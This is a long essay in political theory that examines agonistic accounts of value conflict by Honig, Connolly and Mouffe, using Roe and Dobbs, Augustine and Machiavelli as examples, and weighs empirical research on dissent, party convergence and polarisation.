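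*Roe* also failed some of the women it seemed to favour. Connecticut paid for poor women to give birth but refused to pay for their abortions unless a doctor judged them medically necessary. The Court upheld this policy in a 1977 ruling, included in Open Casebook's *Roe's Immediate Aftermath*, because the Constitution does not oblige states to pay the medical expenses of the poor. A poor woman might therefore be unable to use her right to an abortion. Reader Supported News' *Roe Was Never Roe After All* quotes the leader of a group formed by women of color, who said that *Roe* had "never fully protected Black women—or poor women". This complaint was easy to overlook while the two main camps argued about whether *Roe* should stand.

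Honig's claim raises the question of whether *Roe* also produced its own opponents. Franklin (2016) cites several writers for the view, which one of them calls the "conventional understanding", that the ruling created the national right-to-life movement. But one of these writers also says that *Roe* brought together "scores of scattered local opposition groups", so many opponents were already active before 1973. The ruling gave them a common target and a reason to organise nationally. This supports a weaker version of Honig's claim, that settlements may change what their opponents want and how they fight without creating the opposition from nothing.

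Supporters of abortion rights may have suffered from treating the question as closed. *The End of Roe* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2022) asks what the movement lost by concentrating on national fundraising and lawsuits at the expense of local activists. Honig's theory suggests one answer: people who believe a court has settled a question stop practising the skills they will need if it reopens. Meanwhile, their opponents kept working. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld most of the restrictions before it, and states went on to pass many more.

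The Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, and the decision met immediate resistance. According to *The Twenty-Seventh Annual Frankel Lecture*, women registered and voted in record numbers that autumn, and abortion rights won in every state where they were on the ballot.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Court, had drawn a different lesson from *Roe*. In 1992 she argued that it had halted a political process that was already moving towards reform, and had therefore "prolonged divisiveness and deferred stable settlement" (quoted in the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *In Support of Dobbs*). Like Honig, she thought that closing a contest by court order could go wrong, but she wanted a settlement that would last. *Roe* is good evidence that a ruling can hide some of the harm it does, but it doesn't show that an open contest would have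 treated women better, since women in states that banned abortion after *Dobbs* lost a right that *Roe* had protected.

### Order as well as contest

Honig thinks politics involves both settling and unsettling, and that virtue theorists go wrong by recognising only the settling. In the 1993 book she says that affirming perpetual contest does not mean celebrating a world with no stable points. People need some settled law even to challenge the law, because nobody can organise a campaign without knowing whether the police will break up the meeting. In her preface to the 2023 anniversary edition, she describes her agonism as a commitment to shared spaces where people "set and reset the terms of living together as equals".

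Honig takes this further in *Emergency Politics*, where she argues that democracy needs maintenance as well as rupture. She admires Louis Post, the assistant secretary of labor during America's first Red Scare, who used his discretion in office to extend due process protections to foreign-born radicals the government was trying to deport. In her account, new rights began to emerge from the friction between dissidents acting together and an official applying the law.

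A settlement can therefore be firm without being final, but Honig offers no general rule for how firm it should be. A constitution that a bare majority could rewrite at every election would protect nobody for long. Requiring large majorities and long delays would make it more secure, but the people it fits badly would wait longer for change. Most liberals accept some compromise between security and ease of amendment. Honig differs from them mainly in expecting every amendment to produce new remainders, whereas a liberal may hope that each one brings the constitution closer to needing no more.

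### Why difference looks like evil

Connolly (2002), in *Identity\Difference*, traces people's resistance to leaving a settlement open to how they come to know who they are. A man may think of himself as white, male, American and a sports fan, and each of these descriptions depends on there being people it does not fit. Hampshire and Mouffe say much the same, but Connolly concentrates on the strain this causes. People need others who differ from them to have an identity of their own, but those others also show that there are different ways to live. People are tempted to relieve the strain by treating the difference as a fault. Kant described Jews as legalistic, which made his own Christian morality look more spiritual. Tocqueville described atheists as restless, selfish and amoral, which allowed him to honour the American passion for keeping them out of public office.

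Connolly's main example is Augustine, a Christian bishop and theologian of the fourth and fifth centuries. Augustine wanted to explain how a world made by a good and all-powerful God can contain evil. For several years he had belonged to the Manicheans, a sect that attributed evil to a force of darkness which the force of light had not yet subdued. As a Christian he could not accept any limit on God's power, so he traced evil to free will, beginning with Adam's disobedience.

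Connolly presents the difficulty with this answer as a dilemma. If Adam disobeyed because of the character God had given him, God seems partly responsible. If Adam did not yet have a character, it is hard to see how he could have made a choice. Augustine met the same problem with the fallen angels and tried to solve it by imagining two men, alike in mind and body, who face the same temptation. Only one gives in, and Augustine argued that only the man's own decision could explain this. A Manichean could have replied that darkness had won in one man and lost in the other. Augustine's argument works only if that reply is forbidden, and he condemned it as heresy.

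Connolly's "second problem of evil" is the harm people do when they secure their own identity by defining as evil or irrational those who expose its weak points. He thinks the temptation to do this comes from the structure of the belief, not just from the believer's temperament. But people can resist it, and Connolly suggests that Augustine's own sense of mystery might have helped Augustine do so.

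Connolly finds the same pattern in American attitudes to welfare. In his view, the groups people vilify tend to be politically weak and to unsettle the majority's confidence. Insecure members of the middle class can blame welfare recipients for high taxes and take sole credit for their own earnings. This interpretation is perceptive, but people might also resent taxes simply because they are short of money.

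Some of Connolly's critics took him to mean that people can change identities like clothes. He replies that much of who we are is contingent, meaning it could have turned out otherwise, but has sunk so deep into our habits and feelings that we cannot change it at will. He also thinks people need an identity to act at all, and he asks them to hold theirs differently rather than give it up.

### Agonistic respect

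Connolly calls this way of holding an identity agonistic respect. Imagine a Catholic and an atheist on opposite sides of a campaign to legalise assisted dying. The Catholic believes that life is a gift from God. The atheist might share Connolly's own "nontheistic gratitude" for the abundance of life. Their relationship is agonistic because both may explain in public where their convictions come from and campaign as hard as they can to win. They show respect by admitting that they cannot prove these convictions to everyone, and by treating each other as equals without first requiring agreement on them.

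Kant thought people could respect one another only because they all recognise the same moral law. Connolly argues that respect is shallow until it extends to people who reject your reasons for respecting them. A Catholic may respect an atheist as a child of God, even though the atheist thinks that idea is false, and they can argue about that too.

Connolly considers it noble for people to question their own faith, but he does not think agonistic respect requires everyone to do so. It is enough if many people accept that others can reasonably contest their faith, and try not to resent this. A devout woman might notice that atheists disgust her, and begin to suspect that the disgust has more to do with feeling superior than with anything atheists do. She can try to overcome the disgust and remain just as sure of God. Connolly's historical example is Bartolomé de Las Casas, a sixteenth-century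 priest who agonised over the suffering Spain caused in trying to convert the Aztecs. He drew on Christian love to revise parts of the doctrine he had brought with him.

Toleration demands less than agonistic respect. On Connolly's account, a tolerant majority puts up with minorities that circle it like satellites, without having to treat its own position as open to challenge. A tolerant Christian town might permit a mosque. Under agonistic respect, the town's Muslims could also question why the public holidays follow the Christian calendar, and the Christians would owe them an argument. Secular citizens would have to give up a privilege too. Many of them think that public reason or fair procedure gives the religions neutral ground to meet on, but Connolly considers this confidence one more contestable faith. He says he likes toleration "well enough" but thinks it suits a society less well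 once people of many faiths share the same territory.

Agonistic respect works between groups that already recognise each other. Connolly later added a second virtue, critical responsiveness, which is a willingness to listen to movements whose complaints do not yet count as injustices. Gay rights is one of his examples. Such a movement looks unreasonable by existing standards, which change only after it succeeds. In Hampshire's theory, excluded people had no standing until they forced an institution to notice them. Connolly asks the people inside to start listening earlier, but they still have to decide which movements deserve a hearing. He would have them consider whether a movement is likely to support pluralism or restrict it, so his own commitment to pluralism serves as a fixed standard after all.

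### Mouffe's objection

Mouffe thinks Honig and Connolly are too hopeful about reconciling politics with ethics. She holds that antagonism is always possible and that no order includes everyone, so she expects whoever decides which demands are legitimate to exclude someone, however generous they are. She also holds that political movements have to build a new order to replace the one they disrupt, and that a theory of contest must explain how. Vázquez-Arroyo makes a related criticism in *Agonized Liberalism*. He describes Connolly's agonistic respect as an ideal of civility, closer to a practical arrangement for living together (a *modus vivendi*) than to democratic contest.

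Connolly can answer part of this. He accepts that pluralism needs limits, and says only that people often do not know exactly where they should be. He also accepts that agonistic respect flourishes most when it is mutual. Believers who insist on imposing their faith set a limit to it, as they do to toleration. Honig recognises the work of building when she writes about maintenance. Both can add, as Thaler does, that Mouffe's own hope of turning enemies into adversaries rests on a moral judgement.

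Mouffe is still right to doubt how much a change of attitude can achieve, and Connolly's discussion of welfare supports her. If insecure people gain something from looking down on a weaker group, politicians have a reason to encourage them, which makes it hard for an appeal for generosity to succeed. Connolly recognises this and supports programmes in health care, education and housing that would make the large middle class more secure, partly so that the cultural right would find it harder to turn people against minorities. But supporters of such programmes have to defeat their opponents before the programmes can change anybody's feelings, so people may sometimes have to win a political fight without agonistic respect before that respect can develop.

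### Does every settlement wrong someone?

Honig needs remainders that carry some moral weight. If the word covers anybody left dissatisfied, then every settlement has remainders, even abolition, which left slaveholders dissatisfied. But abolition did them no wrong, and nobody should keep the question of slavery open for their sake.

Honig retells a story of Williams's that comes closer to supporting her claim. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon a militia that is about to shoot twenty captives. The commander offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot the other one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, but that he should also feel remorse and express it in what he does afterwards. Honig wants democracies to do the same after terrible decisions and stay for "the cleanup". By the same reasoning, the villagers may have a just complaint even if the town needed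 their valley, and the town may owe them more than the price of their houses. The story shows that the best available decision can leave a moral debt, but not that every decision does, since few laws resemble Jim's choice.

Honig's arithmetic example does not establish the general claim either. Dividing 100 by 10 leaves no remainder, so a reader could just as well take the comparison as a reason to look for a better divisor. She could reply that people, unlike numbers, change in response to how institutions divide them. This reply is convincing for laws about schooling, marriage or work, which shape whole lives, but less so for a law about the size of envelopes.

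Connolly offers a broader argument, based on a case that Michel Foucault made famous. In 1835 a young Frenchman named Pierre Rivière killed his mother, sister and brother, then gave the authorities a memoir explaining what he had done. The doctors and lawyers had two categories for such a man, responsible criminal and monomaniac, and the memoir fitted neither. They disagreed about which he was, but most agreed that he had to be one or the other. Connolly concludes that ethics is impossible without standards of responsibility, yet any set of standards also does violence to the people we judge by it. The case supports a more modest claim, that general categories fit some people badly and those who rely on them may not notice. A court could add a third category, which would fit other people badly, but the misfit might be much less serious.

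The argument is stronger as a claim about what people can know. Perhaps some settlements wrong nobody, but citizens cannot easily tell whether theirs is one of them, because it has shaped how they judge. The adults who went through the single-language schools are poor judges of what was lost there. Connolly lists standards that people once treated as final for deciding whom to include, such as Plato's Forms, Christianity and secularism, and observes that many later felt forced to reconsider. This history doesn't prove that the next standard will fail too, but it is a good reason to keep some way of challenging it. It supports contestability, the standing possibility of challenging and changing a settlement, more than it supports conflict, because that possibility is worth having even when nobody uses it, as an appeal court is in a year without appeals.

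### A settlement with no remainder

In a passage sumita-m quotes, Honig writes that virtù theorists want contest to continue "for the sake of those perpetually generated remainders". On its own, this implies that contest is an instrumental good, and that a settlement that left nobody with a just complaint would remove the need for it.

It would matter, though, how the complaints had ended. If the other languages died out, the single-language law would eventually stop producing slow learners, but nobody would object to it only because the people who might have objected no longer existed. Honig's account of how settlements form people gives good reason to be suspicious when everyone seems content, but it doesn't give us a way to tell real satisfaction from this kind of silence. And even a settlement that suited everybody alive might not suit their children.

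Honig has another reason for keeping settlements open, which does not depend on remainders. If living as equals includes setting and revising the terms together, citizens need the power to reopen a settlement even when it serves them perfectly well. Contestability would then be a constitutive good, a necessary part of political equality. Conflict itself would not be, just as it was not for Arendt, because citizens who all chose to leave the question alone would still be equals.

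Connolly doubts that anybody wants a politics that puts contest above everything else. He cares more about the variety of ways to live, and about respect between the people who live them. He would have little to regret if the Catholic and the atheist compromised on assisted dying and each kept their own faith, but much more if the campaign ended because one of those faiths had disappeared.

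## What open conflict is said to produce, and the evidence

Honig wants contest to continue for the sake of the people whom settlements harm, and Mouffe wants it because she thinks democracies decay without it. Both value conflict at least partly for its effects, so their arguments depend partly on claims about cause and effect. Machiavelli, John Stuart Mill and the economist Albert Hirschman made similar claims, though none of them was an agonist. Evidence could support or weaken such claims, but much of the research bears on value conflict only indirectly. Psychologists have mostly studied small groups solving problems that have a correct answer, and political scientists have mostly studied how people vote.

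### Machiavelli on the quarrels of Rome

In his *Discourses* (Standard Ebooks edition), Niccolò Machiavelli argues that every republic contains two factions, the nobles and the people, and that all laws favourable to freedom come from the conflict between them. He makes this argument in a chapter on the quarrels between the Roman senate and commons, where he disagrees with the many early sixteenth-century readers of Roman history who thought that luck and a good army had saved a badly governed city.

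Machiavelli wrote that when the Roman people wanted a law, they shouted against the senate, ran through the streets, shut their shops and left the city, or refused to enlist as soldiers until the senate gave them part of what they asked for. They won the tribunes this way, magistrates who gave the people a voice in government and guarded their freedom. He argued that good laws then led to good training, and good training to virtuous conduct. He also thought these quarrels did little harm, since in the more than three hundred years between the expulsion of the Tarquin kings and the time of the Gracchi brothers, they sent no more than eight or ten citizens into exile and led to very few deaths.

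This account is better than general praise of tumult because it explains why the nobles gave way: they needed soldiers. If the senate could have fought its wars without the people, it would have had much less reason to listen to them. August and Westphal mention a modern case in which disruption also had to come before discussion. The American civil rights movement used civil disobedience to get racial inequality onto the political agenda.

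Rome is only one case, though, and Machiavelli ends his count at a point that favors his argument, before the violent deaths of the Gracchi brothers, who wanted to redistribute public land. Later in the *Discourses*, he blames the dispute over land for the ruin of the republic. In his history of Florence, he says that quarrels between nobles and people there ended in exile and death, whereas in Rome they had ended in laws. Part of his explanation is that the Roman people wanted to share high office with the nobles, while the Florentine people wanted to exclude the nobles from government. In Mouffe's terms, the Romans fought as adversaries and the Florentines as enemies. Machiavelli's histories therefore support the claim that conflict sometimes produces free institutions, but not that it usually does. We also can't know whether the Roman people would have gained their tribunes without the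 quarrels.

### Mill on opinions that nobody opposes

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave two reasons to want opposition even to opinions that seem obviously right. First, the opposing view may be wholly or partly true, so people who silence it lose the chance to correct a mistake. Second, even when the accepted opinion is entirely true, people forget the reasons for it if nobody contests it, and then gradually forget what it means, until it becomes a "dead dogma" that they repeat without acting on it. Mill's example was Christians who sincerely say that the poor are blessed but live by the customs of their neighbours.

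Mill treated conflict of opinion as an instrumental good and did not want disputes to last forever. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and he welcomed this. He regretted only that people would lose a useful exercise, and he hoped teachers would invent a substitute that made the difficulties of a question as vivid as a real opponent would.

Psychologists have tested something close to his claim about correcting mistakes. In *Minority Influence, Divergent Thinking and Detection of Correct Solutions*, Charlan Nemeth and Julianne Kwan (1987) briefly showed people strings of letters such as "tDOGe" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed. Most people see "dog". The experimenters then told some participants that most of their group had first noticed the backwards word, "god", and told others that only one person had. Everyone then looked for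 as many words as possible in new strings. Participants who thought the majority had read backwards tended to copy that method. Those who thought only one person had read backwards searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and they found more words. The lone dissenter helped by making people search more widely, although reading backwards was no better than reading forwards.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) used a more realistic task in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asking 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. Each member received different information, and they could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even when every member was wrong, and better still when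 one member already favoured the best candidate. Disagreement helped largely because it made the groups discuss the candidates more intensively and share more of what each member knew.

Pretended dissent seems to help less than real dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people who played devil's advocate. This is a problem for Mill's hope that teaching could replace live opposition.

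Mill's claim that unopposed beliefs grow weak also has some support. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that Americans had almost never heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. A short essay attacking these beliefs weakened them badly. Reading arguments for a belief beforehand gave little protection, but reading objections together with replies gave much more. Encountering objections therefore strengthened people's hold on a belief, as Mill predicted. But McGuire supplied both the objections and the replies in writing, so this benefit, at least, does not require a live opponent.

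### How far the experiments carry over to values

The experiments on group decisions all used tasks with a correct answer. Participants looked for words in strings of letters, or chose among candidates, one of whom the researchers had designated as best in advance. The researchers could tell that dissent improved the results by checking them against these answers, which nobody could do for a group's decision about abortion.

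Any dispute over values is also partly a dispute about facts. People who argue about abortion law also disagree about how many women would travel elsewhere if their state banned it, and about when a fetus can feel pain. The experiments give some reason to think that open disagreement helps people get such facts right. But most participants were strangers who met once, wanted to solve the problem and had little to lose. Campaigners who want to win may use an opponent's facts differently.

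The value question itself is harder. The case of the job candidates is roughly parallel, because each group of citizens knows something about how a law affects its own members, and an argument may bring this knowledge out. The town meeting about the reservoir might learn from the villagers that their parents are buried in the valley, a fact that would make its decision better informed. But the experiments cannot show how much the graves should count against the town's need for water, or whether a group that argued about this would weigh them better than a group that did not.

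Mill's point about forgotten reasons applies more directly to values. In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson suggested that people hold values such as helpfulness much as McGuire's participants held their views on toothbrushing, firmly but with few arguments for them. When they asked people to analyse their reasons for holding certain values, the importance people gave to those values changed, but it changed less if people had received supporting arguments beforehand. This fits Mill's claim that people give little thought to what everyone around them accepts. It does not show that a society whose values had faced opposition would live by them any better, which is the kind of effect Mill's example of the Christians was about.

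### Hirschman on conflicts that bind

Albert Hirschman's *Social Conflicts as Pillars of Democratic Market Society* (2013), a reprint of a 1994 essay, is about what conflict does to the people who fight rather than to opinions, which were Mill's concern. He was answering writers who thought modern societies needed more community spirit, an enthusiasm he distrusted. In his view, people in a democracy with a market economy develop ties by bargaining over one conflict after another, without ever reaching a full consensus.

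Hirschman thought conflict could hold a society together or break it apart, and his argument depends on the kind of conflict. Many disputes in market societies are about how much of something each side gets. For example, a union asks for a rise of eight per cent, the employer offers four, they settle on six, and next year they start again. Each side can get part of what it wants because the thing in dispute can be divided, and nobody regards the settlement as final because the dispute will recur. After many rounds, people get used to settling and have some reason to trust that they can reopen the matter. Hirschman contrasted these disputes with "either-or" conflicts, such as those over religion or ethnicity, where the thing in dispute is much harder to divide.

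This limits what agonists can take from him, since the conflicts that interest them most are often either-or. Some value conflicts are partly divisible. A legislature can allow abortion up to twelve weeks, or permit it without funding it. But a citizen who believes that abortion kills a child will not see a twelve-week limit as half a victory, the way a union sees six per cent.

Evidence about war fits Hirschman's distinction loosely. Genicot and Ray (2024) report the observation that warring groups differ in ethnicity or religion more often than in wealth. If class conflicts are mostly about income, which people can divide, this is what Hirschman would expect. However, groups that differ in religion may be fighting over land or oil. Machiavelli's account of Rome also fits the distinction poorly, because he blamed the city's ruin on a dispute over land, which people can also divide.

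Conflict sociologists have studied more closely how conflict binds people together. August and Westphal list several ways it can hold a democracy together. It lets people air grievances, gives new groups a place in public life, and draws attention to problems that officials have missed. Conflicts also restrain one another when they divide people along different lines. Two neighbours may take opposite sides over immigration and the same side over a new road, so each has reason not to treat the other as an enemy in everything. Outside pressures limit conflict too. People get bored, run out of money or have to go to work, and lawsuits drain both parties' energy.

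But August and Westphal also describe how the same process can make a conflict worse. When a group is threatened from outside, its members draw closer together, become more committed, push out those who are neutral or doubtful, and think worse of their opponents. Their growing hostility then draws the other group together in turn. So conflict may bind people strongly to their own side while driving the two sides apart. Cross-cutting ties can slow this down, but they become unreliable once a conflict has escalated far enough.

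One example is the conflict over abortion in a Boston suburb, which escalated until someone carried out a lethal attack on a Planned Parenthood clinic. Leading figures from both camps later revealed that they had been meeting for talks, and that they had come to see trade-offs in their own positions and formed close relationships with their opponents. This shows that an either-or conflict over values can create strong ties between adversaries, but the ties came from deliberate, patient conversation after the attack, not from ordinary political combat.

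Researchers have hardly tested Hirschman's argument as a whole. A test would need to compare otherwise similar societies that differ in how many repeated, divisible conflicts they have, and measure whether people trust each other more where these conflicts are more common. The cause might also run the other way, with trust making the bargaining possible.

### When parties converge

Mouffe's argument is easier to test, because party programmes and votes leave records. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, she argues that when the main parties converge, people's passions move to nationalist, religious or ethnic identities, or to confrontations over moral values that neither side will negotiate. She thinks this helps to explain the success of right-wing populist parties, which were often the only ones to offer people a "we" and hope of change.

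Spoon and Klüver (2019), in *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?*, examined more than 100,000 votes in 30 elections in 16 European countries between 2001 and 2013. They measured convergence by how similar the mainstream parties' manifestos were on a left-right scale. As these parties became more alike, their supporters were more likely to switch to a party outside the mainstream, which supports the first part of Mouffe's causal chain. But 13% of the switchers chose nationalist parties, the outcome she feared, while some 36% chose communist parties and 26% chose greens. A voter who leaves a social democratic party for a communist one has found a different economic programme, which is roughly the kind of choice Mouffe wants voters to have.

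Spoon and Klüver counted the voters who left mainstream parties but not those who came back. Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi, in *Comparative vote switching*, counted both, using 156 elections in 18 West European countries. They measured the distance between the largest mainstream left and mainstream right parties on a scale of about four units. For each unit the two moved closer, mainstream parties lost a further 0.86% of the electorate to challengers (plausible range 0.19% to 1.55%). They also seem to have won back an extra 0.29%, though this could easily be zero. The net effect is therefore uncertain. The estimated probability that convergence produces net losses to challengers is 87.5%, which is suggestive but well short of what researchers normally require.

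Convergence did predict a net loss of voters from the mainstream right to the radical right. It also made voters move in and out of social democratic parties more often, but it did not explain the decline of those parties or the growth of the greens and the radical left. Mouffe's chain thus holds best for conservative voters, although she puts much of the blame on social democrats for abandoning the working class.

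### Why voters leave

When the main parties move to the centre, voters at the edges may leave because no big party represents their opinions any more, which has little to do with passion. Grant and Tilley (2022), in *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence than the right*, tried to separate this explanation from one closer to Mouffe's, in which people attach themselves to a party because it stands for something distinct from its rivals. They used surveys from 71 elections in 20 countries and compared voters who were equally close to their nearest mainstream party. Those who saw a wider gap between the parties were still more likely to feel attached to one of them. Each standard deviation increase in the perceived gap was associated with about 35% higher odds of attachment, and the link was about twice as strong for the centre-left as for the centre-right.

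This is good evidence for the part of Mouffe's theory about identification, but loyal supporters may exaggerate how different their party is, so the attachment could produce the perceived gap. Grant and Tilley therefore ran an experiment in Germany in 2019. They gave people true information about either how the parties had grown more alike or how they were moving apart. Among former Social Democrat supporters with little interest in politics, those who read about convergence felt an estimated 1.2 points less close to the party on a four-point scale. The differences for Green and Christian Democratic supporters were not statistically significant.

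The experiment is weaker evidence than that number makes it seem. It included only 181 former Social Democratic supporters, split into five groups. Those who read only basic information about the parties were about as weakly attached as those who read about convergence. So news that the parties were moving apart may have strengthened loyalty, without news of convergence weakening it. People who read about convergence in both policies and coalitions did not differ significantly from those who read about parties moving apart, which is hard to explain if convergence weakened loyalty.

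Parties can also look alike because they govern together. *Losers together*, a study of grand coalitions in the European Union, finds that mainstream parties lose votes after joining one, though fewer than earlier studies had suggested. It also finds that parties do not tend to join these coalitions after bad election results. This counts against the idea that parties already losing votes form grand coalitions and then keep losing for the same reasons.

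### The rise of the radical right

Convergence could cause some voters to switch without explaining much of the radical right's growth. In *Decomposing the Rise of the Populist Radical Right*, Danieli, Gidron and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the sources of that growth. They combined party manifestos with surveys of about 60,000 people in 22 European countries, and compared 2005–2009 with 2017–2020. Changes in parties' positions accounted for 1.0% of the increase, and changes in voters' opinions and backgrounds for 6.1%. Changes in voters' priorities accounted for 43.5%, as people who had long held conservative views on culture began to vote on them and paid less attention to economic policy. The remaining 49.4% fell outside these categories and came mostly from the growth of new parties.

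The figure of 1.0% looks very damaging to Mouffe, but she could reply that voters stopped choosing parties by their economic policies because those policies had become so similar, which left culture to fight about. Danieli and colleagues accept that their method cannot rule out the possibility that changes in the parties led voters to change their priorities. Their finding that voters had held the conservative views all along also fits Mouffe's image of passions in search of an outlet. Still, the reply is a hypothesis, and other things, including immigration and new media, could also have changed voters' priorities.

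Hungary is a difficult case for her because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, took power in 2010 after years of bitter rivalry with the Socialists, the other main party. Pew Research Center's *Right-Wing Populism in the Decade Since Brexit* (2026) notes that Fidesz won four national elections in a row before losing in April 2026, and that right-wing populists have become a regular part of European politics regardless of the result of any single election. It lists economic frustration and cultural grievances among many causes. Convergence between the main parties is probably one cause in some countries and a minor one in others.

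### The harms of polarisation

Mouffe wants parties to differ more, but a good deal of evidence suggests that this has drawbacks. In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of party or policy. Voters were also less willing to punish an undemocratic candidate when the two candidates' programmes were further apart. This makes sense, because a voter who badly wants to stop a ban on abortion has more to lose by voting for a candidate who respects democratic rules but supports the ban. The clear choice Mouffe asks for can therefore weaken the rules that keep opponents from becoming enemies.

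Graham and Svolik were partly concerned with polarisation as the distance between parties' programmes. Other researchers worry about dislike between parties' supporters, but the evidence that this harms democracy is less clear. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (2023), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood used experiments that changed how warmly Americans felt towards the other party, but support for democratic norms did not change. A short experiment cannot reproduce years of hostility, and hatred between citizens may be bad for other reasons. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that friendlier feelings would protect democracy.

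Grant and Tilley suggest that polarisation may do more harm in the United States because so many institutions there can block a decision, which leads to gridlock and government shutdowns. In a parliamentary system, a sharper opposition might instead hold the government to account more closely. They leave this possibility for others to investigate, and wonder whether some European party systems suffer from too little difference between parties.

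Agonists can answer that they never defended every kind of polarisation. Westphal, in *Polarization, Agonism and the Crisis of Democracy*, argues that agonistic theory helps to explain why polarisation is a problem, since Mouffe distinguishes between antagonism and agonism. This is a fair answer as long as people can tell the two apart before they know how a conflict turned out. If agonists called a conflict antagonism only after it had done harm, no evidence could count against the claim that agonism is beneficial. August and Westphal complain that Mouffe never specifies exactly what separates antagonism from agonism. A researcher could distinguish them by measuring separately how far apart the parties are and whether each accepts the other's right to govern if it wins. Graham and Svolik's results suggest that a wider gap makes this acceptance harder to sustain.

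### How the four arguments stand

Mill's argument has the best support where it concerns facts. Real dissent makes small groups search harder for information and share more of what they know. There is also some evidence that people have little idea why they hold values that no one opposes, but it doesn't show that open conflict makes them live by those values.

The evidence supports the link Mouffe draws between distinct parties and citizens' attachment to them. It gives only uncertain support to the claim that convergence between parties drives voters towards challengers overall, with the clearest effect on the right, and it weakens the claim that convergence explains most of the rise of the radical right. Research on polarisation also weakens any general case for sharper conflict. Machiavelli and Hirschman describe plausible mechanisms, but neither argument has been tested in a way that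 could separate the effects of conflict from those of existing institutions and trust.

None of these studies compares adversaries who fight over values with similar people who have stopped fighting because they came to agree. Researchers could approximate this comparison using local assemblies that face the same question about values, recruiting members who disagree for some and members who agree for others. They could then ask the people affected by each decision whether anyone had considered their claims. The answers would show whether conflict had made assemblies less likely to overlook people, though not which decision was right.

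## Is conflict over values good in itself?

Suppose the comparison between assemblies showed that those that disagreed overlooked just as many people as those that agreed. Someone who valued conflict only because it helped assemblies overlook fewer people would then have no reason to prefer the ones that disagreed. Someone who thought conflict was good in itself, or a necessary part of something good, would still prefer them. Agonists often write as if they held the second view, but many of their reasons support only the first.

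### Emancipation and self-development

Fossen argues that valuing pluralism is not in itself a reason to value contest, and he asks what else agonists aim for. He finds that Mouffe, Honig and Connolly want contest for the sake of emancipation, meaning a permanent effort to expose and reduce the harm exclusion does. The political theorist David Owen, who draws on Nietzsche, wants it for the sake of perfection, meaning the continual development of citizens' virtues and abilities.

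According to the argument from emancipation, a supposed agreement can harm people by hiding the fact that some of them never agreed and by making anyone who objects look irrational. Honig's example is Rawls's account of punishment. If citizens believe that reason fully justifies a prison sentence, they stop feeling uneasy about it and see the prisoner as someone who failed to be reasonable. Honig thinks people punish from mixed motives, including vengeance and a wish for order, so punishment is "never simply the right thing to do". Contest gives prisoners and their supporters a way to make others notice the violence of punishment. These agonists treat contest as a remedy, which is permanent only because they think the harm will never wholly disappear. Fossen adds that they say little about how the remedy works.

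Honig admits that endless contest is "not easy to celebrate" and rejects the belief that politically active lives are necessarily fuller than others. Owen comes close to that belief. He calls politics "the highest form of human activity" because it is where citizens argue about which virtues their community should cultivate. They compete to excel by the standards they already have and also over what those standards should be. In a town that is arguing about whether its schools should prize obedience or independence, people have to defend their ideas of a good character and may revise them. The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that even if liberal democracies produced "bland, calculating, petty, and unheroic" people, it might be reasonable to accept this for the sake of political freedom. Owen replies that this trade-off is unnecessary, because people become free by exercising their abilities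 in public.

Honig can appeal to liberals' existing concern about harm. Owen's position is harder to defend because it asks them to accept a new purpose for politics. A gardener who never goes to a political meeting may still live very well. Owen also has to show that people need opponents to develop, and that friends with different views and plenty of time to talk would not be enough.

### Where the theories stand

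The table sorts the main theories by the claims they make about conflict. Fossen quotes the words from Honig, Connolly and Owen.

| Theorist | Is conflict unavoidable? | Is it no defect? | Is it good, and in what way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Yes: values clash, so people will collide over them | Yes: both sides may be defending real goods | No: he wanted to soften it |
| Hampshire | Yes: "Conflict is perpetual" | Yes: he writes of "the normality of conflict" | As a means: class conflict "has led to new ideas of substantial justice"; hearing both sides is a part of justice |
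| Mouffe | Yes: it is "illusory" to expect an end to antagonism | Yes: she denies that conflicts are mere "disturbances" | As a part of modern democracy, "the very condition of existence" of it; also as a means of defusing hostility |
| Honig | Yes: every settlement leaves remainders | Yes: a good order can still fit some people badly | As a means: without it, remainders "could disempower" citizens |
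| Connolly | Yes: people need others who differ from them to have an identity | Yes: others can reasonably contest any faith | As a means: it stops injustices becoming "too thoroughly naturalized" |
| Owen | His argument does not depend on this | Yes: people need rival perspectives in order to develop | As a part of the good life |
| Nietzsche | Cruelty and envy, yes; contest, no, because one rival may win outright | Yes: the Greeks saw envy as a god's gift | As a means to excellence; on Acampora's reading, as a part of it |
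| Arendt | Only to be expected where people are free to act | Yes: it comes from plurality | Acting among equals is an end; conflict is a likely result of it |

These theorists all agree that conflict is not a defect, but they differ most over whether it is good. None of them clearly values conflict as an end in itself. Owen comes closest, but he values it as part of a life of self-development. Machiavelli valued it for its effects on laws, Mill for its effects on opinions, and Hirschman for its effects on social ties.

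Two of the entries are open to dispute. Hampshire uses the phrase "both unavoidable and desirable" to describe the diversity of languages, cultures and loyalties, though it can sound like praise of conflict. Mouffe has two answers because she gives two kinds of reason, and someone could accept her warning about the extreme right without accepting her view of what democracy is.

### Why permanence proves little

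Something can last without being good. Berlin expected values to keep clashing but still wanted less conflict. The great evils that Hampshire lists, such as massacre and torture, hardly vary from one age to another. Their persistence does not make them good, so the persistence of conflict cannot make conflict good either. An argument that conflict is good because it lasts needs another premise, such as that whatever comes naturally to people is good for them. Hampshire does say that contests of all kinds come naturally, but some natural contests, such as family quarrels over a will, are not good for people.

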